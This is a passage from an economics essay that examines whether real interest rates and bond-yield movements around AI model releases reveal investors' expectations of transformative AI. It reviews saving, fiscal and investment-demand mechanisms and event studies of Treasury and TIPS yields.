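The second step also fails if people who become very rich save more instead of less. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy in which AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does work that people used to do. The owners of this capital receive the income from that work. They enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, so they save more as their wealth grows. With more savings to invest, they accept lower returns.

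There is some evidence for this behaviour. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) found in American tax records from 1963 to 2019 that saving by the richest 1 percent has surged since the 1980s. They think this increased demand for safe assets as much as the better-known flood of savings from abroad. A related summary, *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, reports that high earners save a much larger share of their income than other people born in the same years. It attributes the fall in real interest rates since the 1980s more to rising inequality than to the ageing of the baby boomers. If AI shifts income further towards the rich, saving could rise and real interest rates could fall again.

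In Caballero's model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ − θc + growth of c

where c is the consumption of the owners of capital and θ measures how much they like being wealthy. Without the middle term, this is the Ramsey rule with σ at 1. In the long run the owners' consumption stops growing, and the rate is ρ/(1 + θW), where W is their wealth. The richer they are, the lower the rate. With the values Caballero uses to draw the paper's graphs, it falls from 3.0 percent in an economy with little AI to 2.6 percent in one with a lot.

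These values are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how far the model is from the scenario Chow and colleagues had in mind. Output in the high-AI economy is only about 11 percent higher than in the other one, and neither economy keeps growing, so the model leaves out the lasting growth that was supposed to push rates up. Growth of 30 percent a year would add 30 points through the last term of the equation, while in the long-run states the owners' love of wealth can subtract at most ρ, which is 7 points here. Caballero did not design the model for explosive growth, so it cannot settle which effect would be larger.

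The timing also makes it a poor explanation for low rates today. The economy moves from little AI to a lot only if investors first become too optimistic about the returns on AI, which drives up the price of capital and sets off a surge of investment. The interest rate rises during that surge because companies are competing for savings, and it falls only after investors have built enough AI capital. If they realise too early that their hopes were exaggerated, investment collapses and the economy returns to having little AI. Someone buying a 30-year bond during such a boom would have to weigh several years of high rates against lower rates later.

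### Growth that makes government debt safer

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron accept that faster growth raises real interest rates, but they object to the fourth step, which infers the real rate from government bond yields. Bondholders also care whether the government can repay them without resorting to inflation. If AI improves public finances, yields can fall even while the underlying real rate rises. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose this as a reason yields might drop when companies release new AI models.

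They start from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so the government keeps most of the extra revenue. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets, while the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages.

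Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. They estimate that this would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took the extra growth into account. An extra half point of growth a year would raise the debt's value by $6.5 trillion, and by 2055 the debt would be about 124 percent of yearly output instead of 172 percent.

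Elsewhere in the same piece, they put the fall at 101 basis points and divide it into three parts. Lower expected inflation accounts for 39 basis points. A smaller *term premium*, the extra yield investors want for tying up their money for a long time, accounts for 44, and investors' willingness to pay more for an asset that is safe and easy to sell accounts for 17. The inflation part doesn't change the real interest rate, so it has no bearing on the original argument.

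Kung and colleagues also include the effect that Chow and colleagues describe, letting real rates rise in the long run by about as much as growth. Without it, the gain from an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would be 2.5 trillion dollars instead of 1.3 trillion, so higher real rates cancel about half of the benefit even when growth changes very little. With growth of 30 percent, they would far outweigh the benefit. An inflation-linked bond pays only the promised purchasing power, even if the government has money to spare. Better public finances can remove the part of the yield that compensates the owner for risk, but they can't offset a 28-point increase in real rates.

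The mechanism is more plausible for smaller changes, but it depends on what the government does with the money. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists other ways the gains could be lost. People may live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers may need support, and an AI arms race may increase military spending. Average tax rates may also fall as income shifts from labour to capital. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab similarly concluded that AI could reverse the growth of the debt, but only if the government does not support the workers who lose their jobs.

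The fiscal mechanism is hard to combine with Maresca's because, as AI replaces wages, people need more public money while the government collects less from taxing work.

### New things to buy

Even if everyone shares the gains and nobody is afraid, the second step still requires that a dollar matter less to people as they get richer. That may not be true if AI gives them new things to buy.

Suppose someone spends 100 dollars a month, divided evenly among ten goods, and that doubling the amount she has of any good halves the value to her of having a little more of it. If AI doubles her budget and nothing new is for sale, she buys twice as much of everything and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her. If AI also creates ten new goods that she likes equally well, she again spends 10 dollars on each, and an extra dollar is worth as much as before. She is much better off but has no more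 reason to borrow. In general, if the number of goods grows at rate h, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + σ(g − h)

The real rate then depends on how much faster spending grows than the number of goods. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, spending growth of 30 percent a year would still produce a rate of 16 percent if the number of goods grew by 15 percent a year. The number of goods would have to grow almost exactly as fast as spending for transformative AI to leave the real rate roughly unchanged.

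Nicholas Decker made a related argument about quality, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI mostly improves goods without changing their prices, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now, so people may want to save more and rates could fall.

Decker's conclusion holds only for some people. A dollar spent on a better television buys more enjoyment, but the buyer already has more enjoyment and may care less about adding to it. With log utility (σ = 1), these effects cancel and a future dollar is worth the same as before. It is worth more if σ is below 1, so people save more, as Decker predicts, but worth less if σ is above 1. Economists' estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so better goods could raise or lower rates. A similar difficulty arises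 if AI makes software and films almost free while land stays scarce, because people might then want to save for the things AI cannot make cheaper.

The best reply to the objection comes from a commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay. The commenter thinks new goods have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the tendency for an extra dollar to matter less as people get richer, and that most investors would expect this to continue. If so, nobody can calculate investors' AI timelines directly from interest rates, but low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon. The growth forecasts that Chow and colleagues studied support this view, because real rates tended to rise when forecasters expected more growth, even though past growth also brought new goods.

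The same discussion raises a possible exception, which is that even very rich people might find an extra dollar extremely useful if AI let them buy extra decades of healthy life. How much they would save would depend on the price of the first added century and how much more the second would cost. An investor who expected such treatments to be expensive might save everything she could.

### Investment demand

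All of these mechanisms work through people who save, but interest rates also depend on companies that want to borrow. If AI makes it profitable to build data centres and power stations, companies compete for the available savings, and the real rate rises until enough people postpone spending.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects strong business investment in AI to push interest rates up, according to remarks quoted in Christensen and Rudebusch (2026). Households might also save less because they expect higher wages, which would raise rates further. Tyler Cowen, an economist and newspaper columnist, likewise predicted that real rates would rise "for a considerable period of time". He acknowledged that most economists expect rates to fall as countries get richer, because savings become more plentiful and lending becomes safer, but he thought the need for capital in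 an AI boom would outweigh these effects.

Higher investment demand makes low rates harder to reconcile with short AI timelines, because anyone who attributes low rates to extra saving must also explain why extra borrowing does not offset it. It also makes high rates harder to interpret. Companies may borrow heavily to build data centres because they expect AI to be a profitable but ordinary technology, which would raise rates even if no one expected abundance or extinction.

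### Saving to own the machines

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), published a year before the paper in which interest rates fall to zero, Maresca presents a model in which they rise sharply. Maresca assumes that AI will replace all human labour on the day it arrives, and that the economy's productivity will then grow by 30 percent a year. The income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of these systems depends on how much capital it owns on that day. In the main case, a household with 10 percent more capital than average gets 10 percent more AI labour.

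Everyone therefore has a strong reason to build up capital before transformative AI arrives. Households in the model initially save about 80 percent of economic output. Because they are identical, they all save the same amount and none ends up with more capital than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less.

So much saving doesn't push interest rates down here as it normally would, because only capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If bonds paid the same return as capital, every household would want to borrow as much as possible to buy capital. The interest rate on bonds has to rise until nobody wants to do this. The return on capital falls as households accumulate more of it, so the gap between the two rates widens.

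Maresca calculated the rates at the start of this race for two AI timelines, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one on predictions from Metaculus, which give more probability to the next few years. For comparison, Maresca also calculated them for a world in which every household gets the same amount of AI labour whatever it owns:

| Timeline | Bond | Equal shares of AI labour | Shares that depend on wealth |
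|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Cotra | 30 years | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Giving the rich an even larger share of AI labour raises interest rates fairly little. In the most unequal case Maresca tried, the one-year rate with the Metaculus timeline rises from 16.3 to 18.5 percent.

Saving 80 percent of output is unrealistic, and Maresca calls these predictions "admittedly extreme". The predicted rise in interest rates depends on the same behaviour, so its size is equally doubtful. People in this model save more when they expect transformative AI, contrary to the second step of the original argument, yet interest rates still rise.

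In both of Maresca's papers, people save more because they fear losing their wages, but the assets they can buy differ. In the 2025 model, every household can buy capital, so borrowers must offer a high rate to attract savers to bonds. In the 2026 model, workers cannot buy risky assets, so they crowd into safe bonds and accept almost no return. According to Blockworks, Maresca regards the two models as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

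Real savers are somewhere between these extremes. Many can buy shares in AI companies through an ordinary index fund, which brings them closer to the 2025 model, although owning shares does not guarantee them a claim on all future AI labour. Someone who thinks shares are too risky, or that the owners of AI will shut small investors out, may still prefer a government bond. We cannot tell from theory alone which group is larger, so we cannot tell whether a widespread fear of displacement would raise or lower interest rates.

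### Scenarios that leave the argument intact

The original argument holds up best when investors widely expect extinction, because if everyone dies, nobody gains at anyone else's expense, the rich have no reason to keep saving, the government's budget stops mattering and there is nothing new to buy.

Some people might still save for the futures in which they survive. The Euler equation already accounts for this with the probability of survival, which is about 40 percent over thirty years if the yearly risk of extinction is 3 percent. For the price of a 30-year bond to stay the same, a dollar would have to matter two and a half times as much to the survivors as it would without AI. That might be true if survival meant displacement or a ruined economy, but not if life went on as before.

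Long-term bonds are also better than short-term ones for detecting this belief. People who expect to die can consume more now, without anyone having to borrow, by letting their machines and buildings wear out instead of replacing them. The one-year rate may then rise only gradually as capital becomes scarce.

The argument also works for abundance if growth is explosive and bondholders expect to share in it. Of the mechanisms that lower rates, only new goods could then keep rates from reflecting that expectation, and the range of goods would have to grow almost as fast as spending. The argument is weakest for displacement, because an investor can be nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and still want to own a government bond.

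## What bond yields have done since ChatGPT

Real interest rates have risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, though by much less than a short AI timeline implies. Thirty-year TIPS yielded an average of 1.60 percent that month, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. They yielded 2.96 percent on August 4, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The ten-year TIPS yield rose from about 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.40 percent on the same day in August. It averaged 2.78 percent in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, and the 30-year yield probably also rose after August.

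These rates are high by recent standards. The 30-year yield averaged 2.73 percent in May 2026, the highest monthly average since the series began in 2010. But more of the rise came before ChatGPT than after it. The 30-year yield averaged −0.44 percent in November 2021. It rose two points over the next year, when few investors were thinking about AI, and about 1.4 points more by August 2026.

Suppose that growing expectations of transformative AI caused all of that 1.4-point rise. By the shortcut for long bonds, investors would have raised the probability they assign to its arrival in any given year by about 1.4 percentage points. If they started from zero, they would now see a 13 percent chance of arrival within ten years and a 34 percent chance within thirty. If the 30-year yield has risen as much as the ten-year yield since August, the chance within ten years would be about 17 percent.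 In the model that Chow and colleagues used, a 50 percent chance within ten years should have added 6.5 points.

The gap between the two yields has also widened. They were about equal at the end of 2022, but by August 2026 the 30-year yield was more than half a percentage point higher. A constant yearly chance of transformative AI would widen the gap, but so would worries about government debt if they led lenders to demand a larger term premium.

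### Ordinary causes of the rise

Higher expected inflation does not by itself raise TIPS yields, and investors did not expect much inflation. On August 4, an ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 4.63 percent, 2.2 percentage points more than TIPS. That gap is roughly the average annual inflation investors expected over the decade.

Inflation affects real rates indirectly, because the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates to fight it. The effect is smaller for longer bonds. If the Fed holds the real short-term rate two points above normal for three years, a ten-year yield should rise by about 0.6 points and a 30-year yield by only 0.2. An oil shock that pushed up prices for a year or two would work the same way. Chow and colleagues attributed most of the two-point rise during 2022 to inflation, war and tighter monetary policy, but this arithmetic suggests that investors also changed their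 expectations about something more lasting.

To measure the lasting part, economists estimate the *neutral rate*, or r\*, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks to the economy had passed. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses four models to estimate it daily from bond prices. The models remove the term premium to estimate the real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. By September 2025, the four estimates had risen by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their 2020 and 2021 lows, mostly between 2021 and 2023.

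Christensen and Rudebusch then asked on which days the increase happened. They listed 52 dates with news about the US budget, 26 dates on which companies released major AI models, and every meeting at which the Fed set interest rates. Around each date they added up the changes in the neutral rate over three trading days, from the day before to the day after:

| Days included | Average change in the neutral rate since its low |
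|---|---|
| All trading days | +1.16 points |
| Around budget news | +0.23 points |
| Around AI model releases | −0.28 points |
| Around Fed meetings | −0.23 points |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, which is probably a high estimate because Christensen and Rudebusch included a wide range of political events as well as official cost estimates. They might have expected a larger effect, because official projections of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20 percent of yearly output over the same period. Budget news had a larger effect on the ordinary ten-year yield, which rose by a total of 65 basis points around the dates of that news. Investors therefore seem to have responded mainly by demanding more compensation for inflation and for holding long-term bonds.

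Before 2020, nearly all of the long decline in interest rates happened within a day of Fed meetings, perhaps because investors used them to update their views about the economy in general. If investors still did this, their reaction to budget or AI news might show up around the meetings instead of on the day of the news. Since 2020, however, the neutral rate has fallen slightly around Fed meetings while rising overall.

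The remaining increase, roughly 1.4 points, came on days with none of this news. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. They suggest looking for a global cause, such as the partial breakdown of international trade and capital markets, because neutral rates seem to have risen in many countries.

Higher expected growth may also have pushed yields up. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of American economists, put productivity growth over the next ten years at 1.3 percent a year in 2023 and 1.8 percent in early 2026. Chow and colleagues found that real rates were about 0.6 points higher for each extra point of expected growth, so this half-point revision might explain 0.3 points of the rise. The forecasters may well have had AI in mind, but if they expect only half a point of extra growth from it, they do not expect anything like the industrial revolution within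 ten years.

### What central bankers expect from AI

Officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about whether AI pushes the neutral rate up or down. Governor Michael Barr expects AI investment to raise interest rates. In a 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, he said that he had already raised his long-run estimate of the neutral rate "modestly because of higher productivity" the year before.

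Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, has called AI "structurally disinflationary". He and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI lowers production costs and expands what the economy can produce, so the Fed can keep interest rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Christopher Waller, another governor, puts more emphasis on government borrowing, which he expects to push the neutral rate up.

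Barr and Warsh are partly talking about different periods. Companies may need to borrow heavily before AI makes them more productive, and prices may fall only afterwards. Neither position requires transformative AI. An official who thought growth might soon reach 30 percent a year would have to revise their estimate of the neutral rate by far more than Barr did, and one who feared extinction would also have to revise it.

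### Yields around the release of new models

The overall level of interest rates reflects everything investors care about, so the effect of AI is hard to pick out. Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how bond yields changed when news about AI arrived. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they studied the days on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI released major new models. They chose these companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different AI systems. The 30 release dates run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

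They measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and from 30 days before to 30 days after. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

Yields move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to find out how often falls of this size would occur by chance. In the *permutation test*, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases, and calculated the change in yields around them. The test assumes that companies choose their release dates within a year more or less at random, which would be wrong if, for example, one company hurried to answer another's release.

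The *time-shift test* avoids that assumption. It keeps the real release dates fixed and slides the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that the dates line up with unrelated movements. But it needs many months of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the releases after July 7, 2025.

They also sorted the releases by whether each one was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. They used a Metaculus question about the date of the first general AI system, which must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. Around 17 releases, the median forecast moved earlier, and around the other 13 it moved later. The table shows the probability of seeing changes at least as extreme by chance, after a correction for the number of different bonds they examined:

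| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is weak, since it passes only one of the four tests at the usual 0.05 level and the 30-day results could easily be chance. The evidence is much better for the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. Investors seem to have bought long-term bonds around the time of good news about AI progress, which lowered yields. Investors expecting abundance or extinction should have sold them.

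Sorting the releases into two groups ignores how far the forecasts moved, so Andrews and Farboodi also ranked them by the size of the change. With 15 days on either side of each release, those that brought the forecast forward the most tended to have the largest falls in yields. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. With 30 days on either side, it dropped to 0.22, which is indistinguishable from chance.

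Yields still fell around the 17 releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, although some of these combinations made the result statistically insignificant. This test matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a banking panic leads investors to buy government bonds whatever is happening in AI. The falls at long maturities were also unusually large compared with those around Fed meetings, inflation and employment reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences.

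### Overlapping windows and early declines

The windows around different releases overlap a great deal. Thirty windows of 61 trading days each add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 820 trading days. In 2025, which had 16 release dates, the average trading day fell within almost four windows.

Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by estimating a separate effect for each day before and after a release. If a Tuesday comes three days after one release and ten days before another, they treat the change in yields that day as the sum of a typical "three days after" effect and a typical "ten days before" effect. This works if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. GPT-4 and Grok 1.5, for example, are unlikely to have had the same effect on the Treasury market. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold, but prefer an imperfect correction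 to none.

The timing of the falls is also odd, because yields usually started to drop 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when the public had not yet seen the model. Some outside organisations had early access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. Rumours may also have reached investors. But the early decline could be a reaction to AI only if enough of this information reached Treasury bond traders two or three weeks before most releases.

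Scheduled Fed news is a useful comparison because investors have a strong incentive to predict it. In a study that Andrews and Farboodi cite, David Lucca and Emanuel Moench found no significant drift in Treasury bonds before Fed meetings between 1994 and 2011. A drift before AI releases could still reflect investors anticipating them, since companies keep their models less secret than the Fed keeps its decisions. Alternatively, the releases may have happened to come when yields were already falling.

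The three-day windows that Christensen and Rudebusch used are less exposed to this problem. They also corrected the date of one release, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Andrews and Farboodi place seven weeks too late. The ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.3 basis points on days within these windows and rose by an average of 0.2 on other days. The falls add up to almost four basis points per release and nearly one percentage point over all 26 releases, but the daily average is only just distinguishable from zero. Yields therefore fell close to the releases, but a large part of the ten-basis-point drop in the longer windows came at other times.

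A three-day window may be too short if investors need time to work out what a model can do. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia did not plunge until January 27. Longer windows capture such delayed reactions, but also more unrelated news.

### How large a change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the Ramsey rule to calculate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the falls. They looked at the real interest rate on loans that begin ten years from now, by which time they assume AI will have started to affect growth. This rate fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates.

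If investors changed only their expectations of growth, and σ is 2, they lowered expected consumption growth by half that amount, or 0.049 points a year. If they changed only their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited plenty, they lowered it by the full 0.098 points a year. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered rates more at longer horizons, but Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign of this.

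Added up over 30 releases, these small changes would mean that investors cut either expected growth by 1.47 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. The cut to growth would remove most of normal consumption growth, at a time when professional forecasters were becoming more optimistic. To cut the chance of an extreme outcome that much, investors would have to have started with one of almost 3 percent a year. By the shortcut for long bonds, that chance would have added about 3 points to the 30-year real rate in 2022, when the whole rate was only 1.6 percent.

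Investors would also have had to be surprised in the same direction repeatedly. If they knew that new models were usually good news for bonds, they would buy well before the next release, and that release should on average have no effect.

Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the implied changes surprisingly large and doubt the model behind them. The model assumes that people can trade and insure against every risk, so one representative household can stand for the whole economy. Under that assumption, a shift of income between workers and owners of capital cannot lower yields.

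These doubts changed the paper's conclusion. The 2025 version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and its abstract attributed the fall in yields to lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reports that Andrews had expected to find growth expectations rising, if anything, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might be worried about AI disrupting the labour market, but said the researchers had no specific evidence for this.

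By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi presented lower growth expectations as only one possible reading. They now conclude that investors "take seriously the possibility of transformative AI", because news about AI moves the prices of assets unrelated to AI companies. This claim is easier to defend, but they define transformative AI broadly and do not estimate when investors expect it. Their conclusion would fit a bond buyer who thinks AI will slowly take over office work during the 2040s as well as one who expects superhuman AI by 2030.

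### Opposite reactions to open models

Almost all the models in these studies are *closed*, meaning that customers can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, modify it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeats the 2025 analysis with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, including releases from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

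Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases, much as in the original study. They rose by 11 to 15 basis points around the open ones. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by only 7 to 10 basis points. When Björkegren combined the two kinds of release, the overall effect was close to zero.

This counts against the view that yields track how soon investors expect transformative AI. Metaculus forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so both kinds of release seem to have carried similar news about the pace of progress. If bond buyers were responding mainly to that news, yields should have moved the same way around both.

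Investors may care more about who will benefit. They could take a powerful closed model as a sign that a few companies will collect most of the gains from AI, and a good open one as a sign that the gains will spread. The mechanisms in which yields fall because workers lose out or the rich save more would then apply mainly to closed models. Björkegren mentions another possibility, that open models encourage many ordinary firms to borrow to build their own systems. Both explanations came after the result, and nobody has tested either.

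The difference may also be a coincidence of timing. Meta released its open Llama 2 model on July 18, 2023, five trading days after Anthropic released the closed Claude 2. The period studied around each release includes 15 trading days on either side, so the two periods share 26 of their 31 days, and the statistical method must separate an upward effect from a downward one using mostly the same data. The difference between open and closed releases is still the most reliable of Björkegren's findings. It holds in most of the alternative tests, while the rise around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

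The two studies seem to disagree about forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that brought the expected date of general AI forward and those that pushed it back, whereas such a difference is the central result of the 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. This may be partly because Björkegren pooled open and closed models, so opposite reactions could cancel out. For closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more when forecasts moved earlier, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around releases that brought forecasts forward, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

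### Rival explanations and the data

The movements in bond yields around these releases don't fit the simplest version of the interest-rate argument, or the idea that AI raises rates by making companies want to invest more. If either effect was present, something else outweighed it.

Kung and colleagues proposed that AI makes US government debt safer by improving the public finances. If investors believed this, *credit default swaps* on that debt, which are insurance contracts that pay out if the borrower defaults, should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that in the period around each release, the price of five-year insurance on US government debt moved much as it did around random dates, with a few exceptions early in the period.

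This counts against the fiscal explanation but does not rule it out, because default swaps do not pay out if a government erodes its debts through inflation, which is the more likely danger in the United States. A stronger objection to the fiscal explanation is that the neutral rate also fell around AI releases, by a total of 23 to 35 basis points depending on which of Christensen and Rudebusch's four models is used. Safer public finances might reduce the term premium or the compensation for inflation, but should not reduce the real short-term rate that investors expect in the long run.

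In Maresca's model, workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds, so yields fall when AI progress speeds up. Caballero's explanation, that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save the gains, could also predict lower yields. But share prices did not jump around the releases and mostly moved as they did around random dates, which makes Caballero's explanation less convincing. Christensen and Rudebusch also point out that data on saving do not support the idea that people have become more cautious.

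The test for uncertainty does not rule out Maresca's mechanism, because the test concerns uncertainty about how fast the whole economy will grow. A worker can be sure the economy will grow quickly and still fear losing her job.

Yield changes around the releases that brought forecasts forward give little support to Warsh's view that AI holds down inflation. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked (TIPS) yields, which measures expected inflation, shrank at long maturities but, if anything, rose slightly at short ones. TIPS yields, which do not depend on expected inflation, fell the most at short maturities.

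At maturities of nine years or more, ordinary Treasury bonds gained more value than TIPS. The price-ratio check that Andrews and Farboodi proposed therefore rules out a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited plenty as the only reason yields fell, though it could be one of several reasons.

None of these explanations accounts for what happened around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back. If good news about AI lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but TIPS yields hardly moved and ordinary Treasury yields fell a little. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really disappointing. They looked at a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 releases, the probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same, for an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. The average gain around the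 17 good releases was 1.3 points.

This may be right for the early releases, but it cannot explain the later ones. By the autumn of 2023, the probability on the second question was above 95 percent and had little room to rise, so almost all of the changes come from 2022 and 2023. Another possible explanation is that yields could have risen by several basis points around disappointing releases, but 13 dates are too few to distinguish this from ordinary fluctuations.

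Any explanation must also fit the rise in real rates over the whole period. Between January 2020 and September 2025, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 1 percentage point on the days around AI releases and rose by about 2.6 points on all other days. AI could also have contributed to the rise on those other days. Investors learn about data centre spending from company earnings reports, and about the spread of AI from how their own firms use it. If such news is gradually raising interest rates, a study of release dates would miss the effect.

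## Whether the bond market could be wrong about AI

Low real rates are a reason to lengthen a short AI timeline only if investors price bonds well. Chow and colleagues think they do because of the *efficient market hypothesis*, which holds that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on that information. If investors could tell from published research that 30-year bonds were too expensive, they would sell them until the price looked right. Under this hypothesis, a price can still turn out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could tell beforehand whether it was too high or too low.

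The sums at stake are large. At the start of 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds with an average *duration* of four years, which means their price falls by roughly 4 percent when yields rise by one percentage point. A three-point rise, which is about what Cotra's timelines imply, would reduce their value by 12 percent, or $2 trillion. Chow and colleagues counted only the bonds with more than ten years left, which account for slightly more than half of that loss, and rounded down to $1 trillion. No trader could collect the whole sum, because the price would fall as she sold, but even a small fraction of it would be a huge reward for being right about AI.

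They also give two examples of markets reflecting information the public did not have. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible, judging by share prices, before anyone had published definitive evidence. In 1954, after American hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had soared (by 461 percent, according to Chow and colleagues), while shares in producers of other candidate metals had not. Alchian concluded that the bombs used lithium, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper because he was right.

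People remember these examples because the market got them right. In both cases somebody already knew the answer, and the news concerned the profits of a few companies. Bond investors would have to judge a technology that does not exist yet and its effect on the whole economy over decades.

Readers of the essay by Chow and colleagues offered Covid as a counterexample. By February 6, 2020, two weeks before American shares began to crash, one of them had discussed stocking up on supplies at home. Another replied that February 21 was the first day when at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. A third pointed out that anyone who bought American shares just before the crash was up 20 percent by the time of the discussion. At worst, investors noticed a familiar kind of danger a few weeks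 late, which is a much smaller failure than being wrong about AI for years would be.

A mistake by the bond market would be easier to explain if traders had never considered transformative AI. One commenter suspected that they had no estimate of its probability, in which case nobody could infer one from bond prices. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because PIMCO, a bond manager, has since published an analysis of how AI could affect interest rates. But an analyst can study AI's effect on productivity without considering growth of 30 percent a year or extinction.

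### Testing the market and the theory together

Eugene Fama pointed out that nobody can test whether a market price is right without a theory of what the right price is, which economists call the *joint hypothesis problem*. At a real rate of 1.6 percent, two investors who were both certain that transformative AI was coming could still have disagreed about 30-year bonds. One who trusted the model that Chow and colleagues used would have sold them, while one who trusted Maresca's 2026 model, in which safe rates fall, might have bought them.

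Chow and colleagues accept that nobody can test market efficiency in isolation. They prefer to ask how fast information spreads into prices, and they think it usually spreads quickly.

Traders face the same problem when they act on a forecast. Someone who foresaw the pandemic in January 2020 would still have had to guess what it would do to real interest rates, which were below zero in 2021 and had risen by two percentage points by the end of 2022. Someone who foresees transformative AI might find it just as hard to predict its effect on rates.

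### A bet that pays when money is useless

One reply to the essay accepts that transformative AI will bring either abundance or extinction, and that people would save less if they expected it. It still denies that low rates say much about when AI will arrive. The argument runs as follows:

1. An investor becomes convinced that transformative AI will arrive in 2035.
2. She could bet that interest rates will rise, but the winnings are useful only if she can collect and spend them before 2035. After that she will be dead, or too rich to care.
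3. Rates will rise before 2035 only if very many people start saving less, or if other traders make the same bet.
4. The other traders are in her position. Each will take over the bet only if someone else will take it over later, and whoever holds it at the end gets nothing of value.
5. So she does not bet. If she changes anything, she spends more of her money now.
6. One person's spending is far too small to affect the interest rate, so the rate stays low.

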